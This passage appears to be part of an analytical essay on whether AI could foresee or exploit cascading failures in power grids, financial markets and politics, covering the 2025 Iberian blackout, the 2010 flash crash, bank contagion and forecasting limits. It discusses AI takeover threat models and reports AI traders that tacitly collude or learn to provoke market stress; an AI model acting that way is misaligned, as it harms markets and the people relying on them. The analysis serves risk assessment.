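### Why a map of the grid can mislead

A map of the grid's connections would not be enough to find these lines. It would look the same whether the three lines in the example carried 750 MW or 900 MW, although a single failure is harmless at 750 MW and disastrous at 900 MW. In 2010 Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack simulated power flows in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared the size of the resulting blackouts with measures of damage based only on the network's connections. The two were only mildly correlated for individual simulations, and the researchers concluded that judging a grid's vulnerability from its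 connections alone can be misleading.

Cascades can also skip over neighbouring lines because a failed line, unlike a toppling square in a sandpile, changes flows across the network and may overload a distant line. Zhou, Li and Lu (2026), in *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, cite an earlier result that which line fails next is statistically independent of its distance, counted in connections, from the last one to fail. This can't hold over unlimited distances on a very large grid. In the largest of the three American networks, Yang and colleagues found that cascades usually stayed fairly close to where they started.

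### Why blackouts vary so much in size

Most disturbances on a grid stay small. Yang and colleagues checked their model against records from the north-western United States, which contain 8,864 line outages grouped into 5,227 events, an average of about 1.7 per event. But blackout sizes are heavy-tailed, so very large blackouts are far more common than if failures were independent.

Feedback is one reason. Suppose that each failure causes g further failures on average. If g is less than 1, the average total is

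1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

This gives 2 failures if g is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. In the simplest version of this model, when g is exactly 1, the chance of a cascade with at least s failures falls as 1/√s, so a cascade a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. Some researchers suspect that rising demand, together with upgrades after each blackout, keeps real grids near g = 1, which would be an example of self-organised criticality.

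Groups of lines also tend to fail together. Suppose that each of 100 lines fails in 1 per cent of disturbances, so that an average of one line fails per disturbance. If the failures are independent, ten or more lines fail together less than once in ten million disturbances. If the lines always fail together, one disturbance in a hundred disables all 100.

Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades*, measured this effect in simulations of the Texas grid under 24 conditions. The variance in the number of failures was 1.2 to nearly 40 times what it would be if the failures were independent. They built a statistical model from the groups of lines that tended to fail together. It matched the simulated range of cascade sizes in 21 of the 24 conditions, and the three exceptions were all times of high demand, when the grid was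 under most strain. Such statistics can help an operator decide how much protection to buy, but they don't predict the size of the next blackout.

### AI that proposes failures to test

Several research groups used machine learning in 2026 to reduce the number of combinations of failures that an operator has to test. Mai and colleagues built a diffusion model, the type of AI that many image generators use to turn random noise into a picture. Given the present state of the grid, their model turns noise into a set of failed components. They trained it on severe combinations of failures picked out by a second network, which had learned only from the intact grid and from single failures. A conventional power-flow calculation checks every set that the diffusion model proposes.

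They tested the system on four standard networks with between 14 and 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. On the 39-bus network, testing every set of six failures took 197 minutes, while the new system finished in about half a second. This comparison overstates the new system's advantage, because an exhaustive test also establishes that no other severe set exists. In a fairer test on the 118-bus network, they allowed each method 200 power-flow calculations. The diffusion model's proposals had an average severity of about 310 on the researchers' scale, compared with about 130 for random sets.

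However, this scale measures the immediate change in power flows and voltages, not whether a cascade follows. The averages also exclude the roughly one in eight proposals for which the power-flow calculation found no solution, although the lack of a solution can be a sign that the grid would collapse.

Mai and colleagues also offer operators a guarantee. If each proposal has a probability p of being severe, the chance that B independent proposals include no severe one is

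(1 − p)ᴮ

If p is 1 per cent, 459 proposals reduce this chance to below 1 per cent. But the researchers estimate p from earlier simulations, so the guarantee may fail when the grid is in an unusual state, which is when an operator most needs it. It also covers finding only one severe contingency, not all of them. If a tenth of the model's proposals are severe, about a tenth of a longer list will be severe too. A further theorem in the paper wrongly implies that nearly all the proposals in a long enough list will be severe, because its proof leaves out a factor in a standard inequality.

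In *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, Biswas and Naeini (2026) tried to predict the final size of a cascade from its first four steps. They combined Llama 3, a general-purpose language model from Meta, with a neural network designed to follow the grid's layout. They simulated 30,000 cascades on each of two test grids, with 118 and 300 buses, starting each cascade with two failed lines. The system sorted the cascades into four size classes, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.94 on the smaller grid and 0.92 on the larger. A random forest, a much simpler method, also scored 0.94 on the smaller grid but only 0.79 on the larger.

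The system was trained on the smaller network, and its skill partly transferred to the larger one. It classified 72 per cent of the larger network's cascades correctly, compared with 44 per cent for always guessing the most common class. With 1,000 labelled examples from the larger network, it reached 83 per cent. But the simulated cascades were extreme. More than a tenth of all lines failed in 88 per cent of the cascades on the smaller network, whereas most disturbances on a real grid soon stop.

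Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on some grids and applied it to others without retraining. It found more of the vulnerable lines than standard measures of a line's importance did, so it could help operators whose networks keep changing. Rahman and Kekatos (2026) ran the largest test, in *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model*, on an artificial Texas-like grid with 6,717 buses. Their system predicted flows and voltages after a single line failure, much faster than the standard exact method and more accurately than the usual quick approximation. They leave multiple failures to future work.

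None of these four groups used live data from a working grid. Mai's and Biswas's groups tested multiple failures on grids of at most 300 buses, while the American grid that Yang and colleagues modelled has nearly 79,000. The AI components were also small, and the version of Llama 3 dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest AI systems of late 2026 could do with good data.

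The simulations by Yang's group and by Biswas and Naeini had a more basic limitation. They used a common approximation that treats the voltage as the same everywhere, and they checked only for overloaded lines. They could not have reproduced the blackout in Spain and Portugal, however many combinations they tested.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. In *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes it as the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind. Excessive voltage, not overloaded lines, drove the cascade.

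The voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so if their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.

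About half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the European grid, in two episodes that started at 12:03 and 12:19. Spanish operators responded by reducing exports to France and connecting 11 more lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that the extra lines helped to calm the swings but made the high voltage worse. The swings had also caused periods of low voltage, during which operators disconnected shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. They later reconnected some, but only about 58 per cent of the country's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32.

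ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, and Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, describe the last minute and a half:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 MW disconnect after a transformer trips |
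| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Albustami and Taha estimate that the first 500 MW reduction removed about 100 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive) of reactive power absorption. The plants that disconnected at 12:32:57 had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. As the voltage rose, relays disconnected other plants, which removed still more absorption. Automatic systems began cutting off customers to make up for the lost generation, but this could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

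Operators could not have stopped the cascade by hand once it was under way, because they had to switch the remaining shunt reactors manually, which took too long. According to Albustami and Taha, the panel concluded that only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds.

### What could have been foreseen

The standard checks gave no warning. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations found the grid N-1 secure all morning. The swings did not count as incidents under the official European criteria either, according to a chapter of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Even during the collapse, Spanish voltages were more than 10 per cent too high for only 16 seconds, short of the 30 needed to count as a violation.

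There were still signs of danger that morning. EPRI reports that voltages in many places rose into the emergency range and reacted unusually strongly to small changes in generation or trade. The number of generators scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review and had an interest in how people explained the blackout. But ENTSO-E also found that voltage control was inadequate, that some conventional generators did not provide the support the rules required, and that Spain allowed voltages too close to the level at which plants disconnect.

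Albustami and Taha asked whether software could have detected the danger while the grid still passed the standard checks. Those checks use the voltage on the main grid, but many relays respond to the voltage inside a plant or in the local network behind it. Albustami and Taha's method calculates the voltage at each relay after a possible event, such as losing a generator or switching a line, and predicts which relays would disconnect equipment before slower controls could react.

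Albustami and Taha tested the method on four standard networks and an artificial 2,000-bus grid that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout. It flagged every event that caused a second disconnection within the time it examined, and no plant it classed as safe disconnected within that time. On the four smaller networks, it also found fast adjustments of reactive power that prevented the disconnections whenever it calculated that this was possible. However, they designed the method after the blackout, with this type of cascade in mind. The results show that this mechanism is predictable, but the method might still miss a different first-of-its-kind failure.

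The method also needs data that the operators did not fully have. ENTSO-E found that many plants' relay settings differed from the official requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Digital Substation reports that local network companies could not see the output of solar installations below 1 MW, many of which disconnected during the cascade. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the official investigators were still missing some data from Spanish companies when they wrote their first report, published in October 2025.

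With complete and current data, the Spanish grid operator could probably have seen that morning that a modest disturbance might start a cascade. It could then have ordered more generators to control voltage. It would not have needed to predict hours ahead that a particular transformer would trip at 12:32:57, which is a much harder task.

A forecast of danger helps only if somebody acts on it. North Macedonia had a blackout on 18 May 2025, which ENTSO-E (2026) also attributes to voltages above the permitted limit. According to AEA, an Albanian energy association, a regional centre had checked the grid beforehand with a five-day-old model because the national operator had not supplied a new one. The centre judged the grid secure, although its analysis predicted excessive voltage at every point on the country's 400-kilovolt network.

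### What an outsider would not know

An outsider would have had much less information than the operators, starting with the state of the grid. Predicting what a failure would do requires knowing the flows, the voltages and which equipment is out of service at that moment. Yang and colleagues obtained their grid data under a non-disclosure agreement, and even those data described past seasons rather than the grid at a given moment. Since the vulnerable lines change with conditions, a plan based on old data could easily fail.

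The outsider would also need the relays' settings, which determine whether a disturbance stops or spreads. In Spain, somebody who knew the official requirements perfectly would still have been wrong about many plants. A more intelligent AI could search faster and guess better from public information, but it could not deduce a setting that an engineer had entered incorrectly years before. An AI with access to the operators' and power companies' own systems would not face this limit, so this protection depends on keeping those systems secure.

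Finally, the outsider would have to predict how people and automatic controls would respond. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout, mostly involving shunt reactors and transmission lines. Each one altered the grid, so a plan made early that morning would have had to anticipate them all. Operators who see a problem developing can also cancel its effects, as they do with most disturbances. But on 28 April, some of the actions that calmed the power swings also pushed the voltage towards the level at which the cascade began.

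## Financial markets: small shocks and traders who adapt

Unlike the physics of a transmission line, market prices depend on people and programs that make their own forecasts and change their behaviour when they learn something new. Small shocks have moved prices enormously within minutes, but in the best-known cases most of the effect was gone within the hour. Losses that leave a bank unable to pay its debts can do far more lasting damage.

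### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of 500 large American companies. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) recounts that the broad market fell 5 to 6 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, briefly sold for one cent, and somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. By 3:08 the E-mini was back at its 2:32 price.

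The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, put much of the blame on how the selling program worked. It was set to account for 9 per cent of all trading in the contract. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 1,800, and at 60,000 it would try to sell 5,400. The rule treated heavy trading as a sign of plenty of willing buyers, but trading was heavy that afternoon for another reason.

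*The Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini trade to work out who was buying. While the price fell, traders who were steadily selling that day sold about 84,000 more contracts than they bought. Steady buyers took about 50,000 of these, and short-term traders took nearly all the rest, but only at much lower prices. Sixteen high-frequency accounts, which trade by computer within fractions of a second, bought and sold more than 300,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 1,400 more than before. Their trading raised the volume, which raised the selling program's sales target, but they absorbed little of what that program sold.

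Researchers still disagree about the cause. Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that the traders who normally keep prices equal across exchanges stopped doing so, leaving the seller with only the buyers on one exchange. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

The most disputed suspect is Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who placed large sell orders he intended to cancel. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the contract that day, and he admitted that they contributed to an extreme imbalance. But the admission was part of a settlement, and his program's orders were gone by 2:40, just before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues found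 that orders placed as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They think he probably didn't cause the crash, and that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

Sarao's record also suggests that his method could not produce a crash on demand. The court found that he had tried to manipulate the contract tens of thousands of times over five years and had succeeded on at least 12 days. Only one of those days had a flash crash. At most, his orders contributed to a crash when the market was already fragile.

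An agent that could recognise a fragile market would have a better chance. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of Menkveld and Yueshen's work, prices on different exchanges drifted apart just before the crash, and the shares affected first were also the first to crash. However, they found this warning sign in hindsight, and it is hard to know how many false alarms it would give. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with the same hour on 9 August 2011, when the market was under similar stress and the E-mini followed a similar path, but without the sudden plunge.

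### Two false reports

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The S&P 500 fell about 1 per cent within minutes. KQED (2013) cites an estimate that this erased $136.5 billion from the value of its companies. Prices were already recovering by 1:11, when an analytics firm warned its clients that the account had probably been hacked (Carrier Management, 2013). The index finished the day 1.04 per cent higher (The Fiscal Times, *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos*).

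This effect was much easier to plan than the flash crash. Anyone could have guessed, without a model of the market, that news of an attack on the president would push share prices down. The hard part was getting into an account that traders trusted. One fund manager told Reuters, in a report carried by The Fiscal Times, that the market would not have crashed if the tweet had come from him. But the hackers couldn't choose the size of the fall or make it last once people checked the news. They may not have cared about prices at all. US prosecutors linked the tweet to the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that says it hacks in support of the Syrian government, according to the Justice Department's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed*.

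A bigger swing followed an apparent misunderstanding on 7 April 2025, when investors were desperate for relief from President Trump's new tariffs. Social media posts, then CNBC and Reuters, reported that he was considering a pause. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces the report to a misreading of an official's remark. According to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion dollar market swings* (2025), the value of American shares swung by $2.4 trillion in ten minutes.

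| | 6 May 2010 | 23 April 2013 | 7 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sale of $4 billion of futures in a nervous market | False tweet of 71 characters | False report of a tariff pause |
| Immediate effect | Fall of 5 to 6 per cent | Fall of about 1 per cent | Swing of $2.4 trillion |
| Duration | 36 minutes | A few minutes | Less than half an hour |
| Close that day | E-mini down 3 per cent | S&P 500 up 1 per cent | S&P 500 down 0.2 per cent |

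The 2025 report moved about 17 times as much money as the 2013 tweet, and the state of the market probably explains much of the difference. Traders had lost a great deal over the previous days and were waiting for news of a pause. Two days later Trump did announce one, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent in a day. Because the announcement was real, checking the news could not reverse the gain.

These brief swings still did harm, because people who sold at the bottom were left with losses when prices recovered. But a plan that depends on share prices staying low would need something with a longer-lasting effect than a false report has.

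### Why predictable patterns disappear

A forecast of a share's price can change the price, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If traders learn on Monday that a share now worth $100 will be worth $110 on Friday, they will buy it until Monday's price is close to $110. The forecast is then useless to anyone who hears it later. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about news that nobody has yet, so price changes can look random even if every trader is well informed.

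This process can't remove every pattern. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody would earn anything by collecting it, and people would stop. Some predictable errors therefore have to remain, large enough that traders can profit from finding them. An AI that finds them more cheaply can profit from smaller errors, and prices should then become harder for everyone else to predict.

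In a 2016 study, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 characteristics that academics had reported as predictors of share returns. Compared with the period the academics had studied, returns from trading on these patterns were 26 per cent lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the patterns were partly flukes. The further drop is roughly what one would expect if investors read the papers and traded on them.

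A trader can also use up a pattern alone, because large orders move the price. In many markets the cost of this, as a fraction of the order's value, is roughly

σ √(Q/V)

where σ is the typical daily price change, Q is the size of the order and V is the day's total trading. Suppose that a share typically moves 2 per cent a day, that people trade $1 billion of it daily, and that an AI correctly forecasts an extra rise of 0.5 per cent:

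| Order | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06 per cent | $4,400 |
| $10 million | 0.20 per cent | $30,000 |
| $28 million | 0.33 per cent | $46,000 |
| $62.5 million | 0.50 per cent | nothing |
| $100 million | 0.63 per cent | a loss of $132,000 |

The most profitable order is about $28 million, however much money the AI has. By the same formula, with a forecast of an extra 1 per cent, the best order would be four times as large and the profit eight times as large. But even a better forecast leaves some limit. Renaissance Technologies, whose Medallion fund has one of the best long-term records in finance, has kept the fund small by returning profits to its investors.

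### What AI traders have earned

Recent AI forecasting systems provide a test of this reasoning. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, describes several of them. One founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Another company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25 per cent with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the overall market rises.

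Alexander asked the first founder whether he could repeat his success over the next seven months, which would have brought him more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar systems were beginning to compete for the rest. Part of the system's advantage was that an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets every week, while a skilled person might spend hours finding one and then be able to put only a few thousand dollars into it before the price corrected.

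Alexander believes these accounts, but they are the founders' own. People whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them at a conference, so a few spectacular results would be likely even if most systems did badly. The public evidence is more modest. Alexander reports that a bot from the company Preseen beat every human in Market Pulse, a finance tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. This is good evidence that an AI can forecast financial questions well, but weaker evidence that it can profit from them, because tournament entrants don't have to trade and a correct forecast doesn't move the price.

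In a public contest in autumn 2025, the company Nof1 gave six general-purpose language models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Two made a profit, and the other four lost about 30 to 65 per cent. The contest was too short to separate skill from luck, and much stronger models have since replaced all six. But it does show that a model can be good at many other things and still trade badly.

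On this evidence, the best AI systems can probably make money from forecasting errors that people haven't corrected, at least in small markets. Making money this way is different from steering a market. The founder's AI profited by moving prices towards the correct value, which other traders had no reason to resist. An agent trying to hold a price at the wrong value has to keep spending money, because anyone who notices the error can profit by trading against the agent.

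### How a loss spreads from bank to bank

Losses last longer when they spread through debts, a process economists call contagion. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) describes the 2008 crisis as a case in which moderate losses in a fairly small market grew into the worst economic crisis since the Great Depression.

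Consider three banks, with all amounts in millions:

- Bank A has 60 in loans and cash, and owes 50 to Bank B.
- Bank B has 10 in loans and cash, and owes 50 to Bank C.
- Bank C has 40 in loans and cash, and owes 80 to its depositors.

If everyone pays, each bank has 10 left over. A bank that can't pay in full fails and hands over whatever it has. In some cases below, a failure also destroys a fifth of the bank's assets, through legal fees and hurried sales:

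| Loss at Bank A | A pays B | B pays C | C pays depositors | Banks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 80 | None |
| 11, failure costs nothing | 49 | 50 | 80 | A |
| 11, failure destroys a fifth of assets | 39.2 | 39.4 | 63.5 | A, B and C |
| The same, but B has 1 more in cash | 39.2 | 50 | 80 | A |

A loss of 10 million harms only Bank A's shareholders. A loss of 11 million brings down all three banks and adds 35.5 million in failure costs. One extra million in Bank B's reserves would have saved both B and C. A change of one million has such a large effect only because all three banks are so close to failing. If each had another 10 million in reserve, neither loss would cause a failure.

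More connections between banks can make a financial network more or less stable, depending on the size of the shock. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2015) summarises research by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi that compares a ring, where each bank has debts only to its neighbours, with a network where every bank has debts to all the others. The fully connected network absorbs small shocks better because many banks share each loss. If the shock is large enough, both networks are among the least stable possible.

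### When nobody can quickly work out who will fail

In the example, one can work out each bank's payments by starting with Bank A and following the chain. Real banks owe one another money in loops, so how much a bank can pay may depend on how much of its own payments comes back to it through other banks. For ordinary debts, Eisenberg and Noe showed in 2001 that a consistent set of payments always exists and that a computer can find it quickly.

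Credit default swaps make the problem much harder. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a third party fails to pay its debts. Suppose Bank A owes 1 million, and its only asset is a swap that pays 1 million if Bank B fails. Bank B also owes 1 million, and its only asset is a swap that pays 1 million if Bank A fails. Solvent insurers outside the network sold both swaps, and a bank that fails pays nothing. If A fails, B gets its money and survives, so A gets nothing and fails, as assumed. But it is equally consistent for B to fail and A to survive, so the contracts don't determine which bank fails.

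With three banks, there may be no consistent outcome. Suppose A holds a swap on B, B holds one on C, and C holds one on A. If A survives, B must have failed, so C must have survived, so A must have failed. Assuming that A fails also leads to a contradiction.

Each of these banks turns a failure into a survival and a survival into a failure, like a NOT gate in a computer. Schuldenzucker and colleagues combined banks into more complicated gates and built networks that work as logic circuits. They proved that deciding whether a network has any consistent outcome is NP-hard if failures have costs. If failures cost nothing, a consistent outcome always exists, but finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete.

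PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the proof that one exists gives no quick way to find it. One example is finding the end of a path in a huge network of one-way paths that never fork or merge. The path must end somewhere, but following it from the start may take an astronomical number of steps. A PPAD-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, so a fast general method for it would solve all the others quickly too, but no one knows of such a method.

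The problem is still hard when rough answers are acceptable. Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks*, showed that it stays PPAD-hard with an allowed error of about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means that a bank pays nothing and 1 that it pays in full. *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps* (2026) identifies restricted kinds of network for which fast methods do exist. Schuldenzucker and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on "naked" swaps, which people hold without owning the insured debt, as in the examples above. Excluding these swaps is an especially useful restriction, because a simple method then quickly gives a good approximation.

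Hemenway and Khanna studied a different model, in which firms own shares in one another, and found that its results can be very sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose that two firms each own 95 per cent of the other, and that the first also owns the only outside asset, worth $100 million. Outside investors' stake in the first firm is then worth $51.3 million. If the first firm actually owns 94 per cent of the second, the stake is worth $46.7 million. If a firm fails when this value drops below $50 million, an error of one percentage point in the data changes whether the model predicts that the first firm will fail.

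They showed that, in general, an error of ε in one holding can change a firm's value by as much as ε/(2r) times the total value of the outside assets, where r is the smallest fraction of any firm that outside investors own. With r at 5 per cent, this formula gives a tenfold magnification, although the paper's example gives twentyfold. The magnification occurs only when there are loops of ownership.

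They also proved that it is NP-hard to find the largest number of failures that a fall in asset values of a given size could cause, even with perfect data and no loops. Under a further assumption about the logic puzzle 3-SAT, no fast method can approximate the answer well. OpenAI's refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis does not disprove this assumption, because the new method for 3-SAT is far too slow to do so.

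These results matter more to a regulator than to an attacker, because only the regulator has to rule out every dangerous shock. But the results concern the worst case, and real networks are small. Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite a European Central Bank stress test that covered 144 banks. Trying all 2¹⁴⁴ combinations of failures is impossible. Better methods may work well on a network of that size, though, and a capable AI might find them.

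The attacker also lacks the data. Banks disclose many of the debts they owe each other only to regulators, and Hemenway and Khanna's example shows how badly a good guess can mislead. Regulators can make the system safer without finding the most dangerous shock. They can restrict naked swaps or require every bank to hold more capital, much as a grid's owner can strengthen the lines that fail most often.

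### Halts, central banks and AI traders that act alike

Exchanges and governments also intervene during a crisis. At 2:45:28 on 6 May 2010, the futures exchange's computers halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover almost as soon as trading resumed. Many people credit the halt. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure, because a fault in the reporting of share trades was corrected at about the same time.

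A halt in one place can also push trading elsewhere. The exchange's owner, CME Group, notes that after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, orders went to other exchanges with fewer buyers, where the share price fell to one cent. The United States has since introduced coordinated halts, which stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day. This happened four times in March 2020. A halt gives people time to check a false report or find buyers, but it doesn't help a bank that has really lost its money.

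Central banks can do more because they can create money. In July 2012, when investors feared that the euro would break up, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. The interest rate on Spain's ten-year debt fell from more than 7 per cent to little more than 5 by the end of the year, although the bank never bought any debt under the programme that followed. A few words had a large and lasting effect, which makes this a better example of a leverage point than the false tweet of 2013. But they worked because investors knew that the bank could buy almost unlimited amounts of debt, and the same words from someone without that power could have had no effect.

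Regulators now worry that many AI traders could act alike. If n traders place orders of similar size, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the typical imbalance between buying and selling is larger than for independent traders by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 traders, a correlation of 0.01 makes the typical imbalance about 3.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation, and a correlation of 0.1 makes it ten times as large. Traders who use the same few AI models could easily become that correlated without noticing, since each sees only its own orders.

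The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that widespread use of similar AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify shocks. It also said an autonomous trading model could learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported that many authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

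Simulations offer some support for these concerns. In a 2025 paper, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let AI traders learn by trial and error in an artificial market. Without communicating or being told to cooperate, the traders learned to compete less fiercely and earned more than they would have in a competitive market. In some cases, they had learned to punish any trader that competed harder. In others, a few early losses had wrongly taught them all to avoid aggressive trading.

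## World events: how far political forecasting can go

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast elections, wars and economic figures about as accurately as the best human forecasters. Some researchers expected AI to get no further than this, because they thought most of the remaining error came from chance, not poor judgement. The results so far are consistent with that view, but also with AI soon overtaking people. An AI could forecast clearly better than people and still not know which small action would change the result of an election.

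### Why extra intelligence might help less over long periods

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman sketch a curve of how forecasting changes with distance. As forecasters look further ahead, even the best possible forecast becomes less certain, and producing it takes more skill and data. Beyond a point called the forecast horizon, the historical average is as accurate as the best forecast, so extra ability stops helping. The curve is illustrative rather than measured, but weather forecasts follow this pattern. The psychologist Philip Tetlock similarly advises forecasters to work on questions of medium difficulty, where effort helps most.

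Barak and Edelman apply this to jobs. They classify the goals of engineers and programmers as short-term because other people can judge a bridge design or a program on its merits. The head of a company or a country needs a strategy that works over many years, and nobody can assess it with confidence before trying it. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to gain a much larger advantage in engineering than in leadership.

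Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, which the human can understand and check against the sales figures. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could follow a strategy too complicated to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of an enormous tree of moves and replies. The owners would have to trust it blindly until the strategy paid off. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to bring much benefit. They conclude that an AI trying to take over would have no overwhelming advantage over people with AI tools of their own.

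AI Impacts accepts part of this argument but corrects one step. It argues that the best rule of thumb for an unpredictable system may itself be hard to find, so top performance may still take great skill, even though each further improvement in intelligence adds less. AI Impacts also doubts the conclusion, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable. It thinks the advantage is smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero.

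A small advantage can matter to an agent that makes many decisions. Suppose an AI makes the right choice 52 per cent of the time where its rivals can only guess. Over 1,000 independent decisions, it has about an 89 per cent chance of being right more often than wrong.

The comparison of the two firms also assumes that the AI chief executive commits itself to one long plan. If it instead revised its plan every month in response to results, it would depend mainly on forecasts a month ahead, where Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well. A human with good AI advisers could do the same, so neither this approach nor the difficulty of forecasting ten years ahead shows which firm would win.

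### What Swedish test scores can show

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the average scores of Swedish men in the army's entrance tests, which Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had compared across occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
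| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman note that leaders score lower on cognitive tests than doctors and lawyers, although many leaders earn more. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

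By that standard, intelligence would not be the key to medicine either, since doctors average only 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. The standard is too strict because employers look for several qualities at once. If they chose the top 0.1 per cent of people by combined score on four equally important, unrelated qualities, those people would average only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean on each. AI Impacts similarly argues that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would explain the Swedish scores without referring to time horizons. Medical schools also select students largely by grades and tests, whereas running a company requires no exam.

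The chief executives' scores are evidence against the claim that longer-range decisions need less intelligence. Barak and Edelman count a decision as longer-range if it covers more time or more people, so the largest firms should need the least intelligence at the top. But average scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7, and pay nearly triples. The scores can't settle the matter, because they compare people who differ by less than one standard deviation and give little idea of what an intelligence far outside the human range would add.

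### The claim that people are already near the limit

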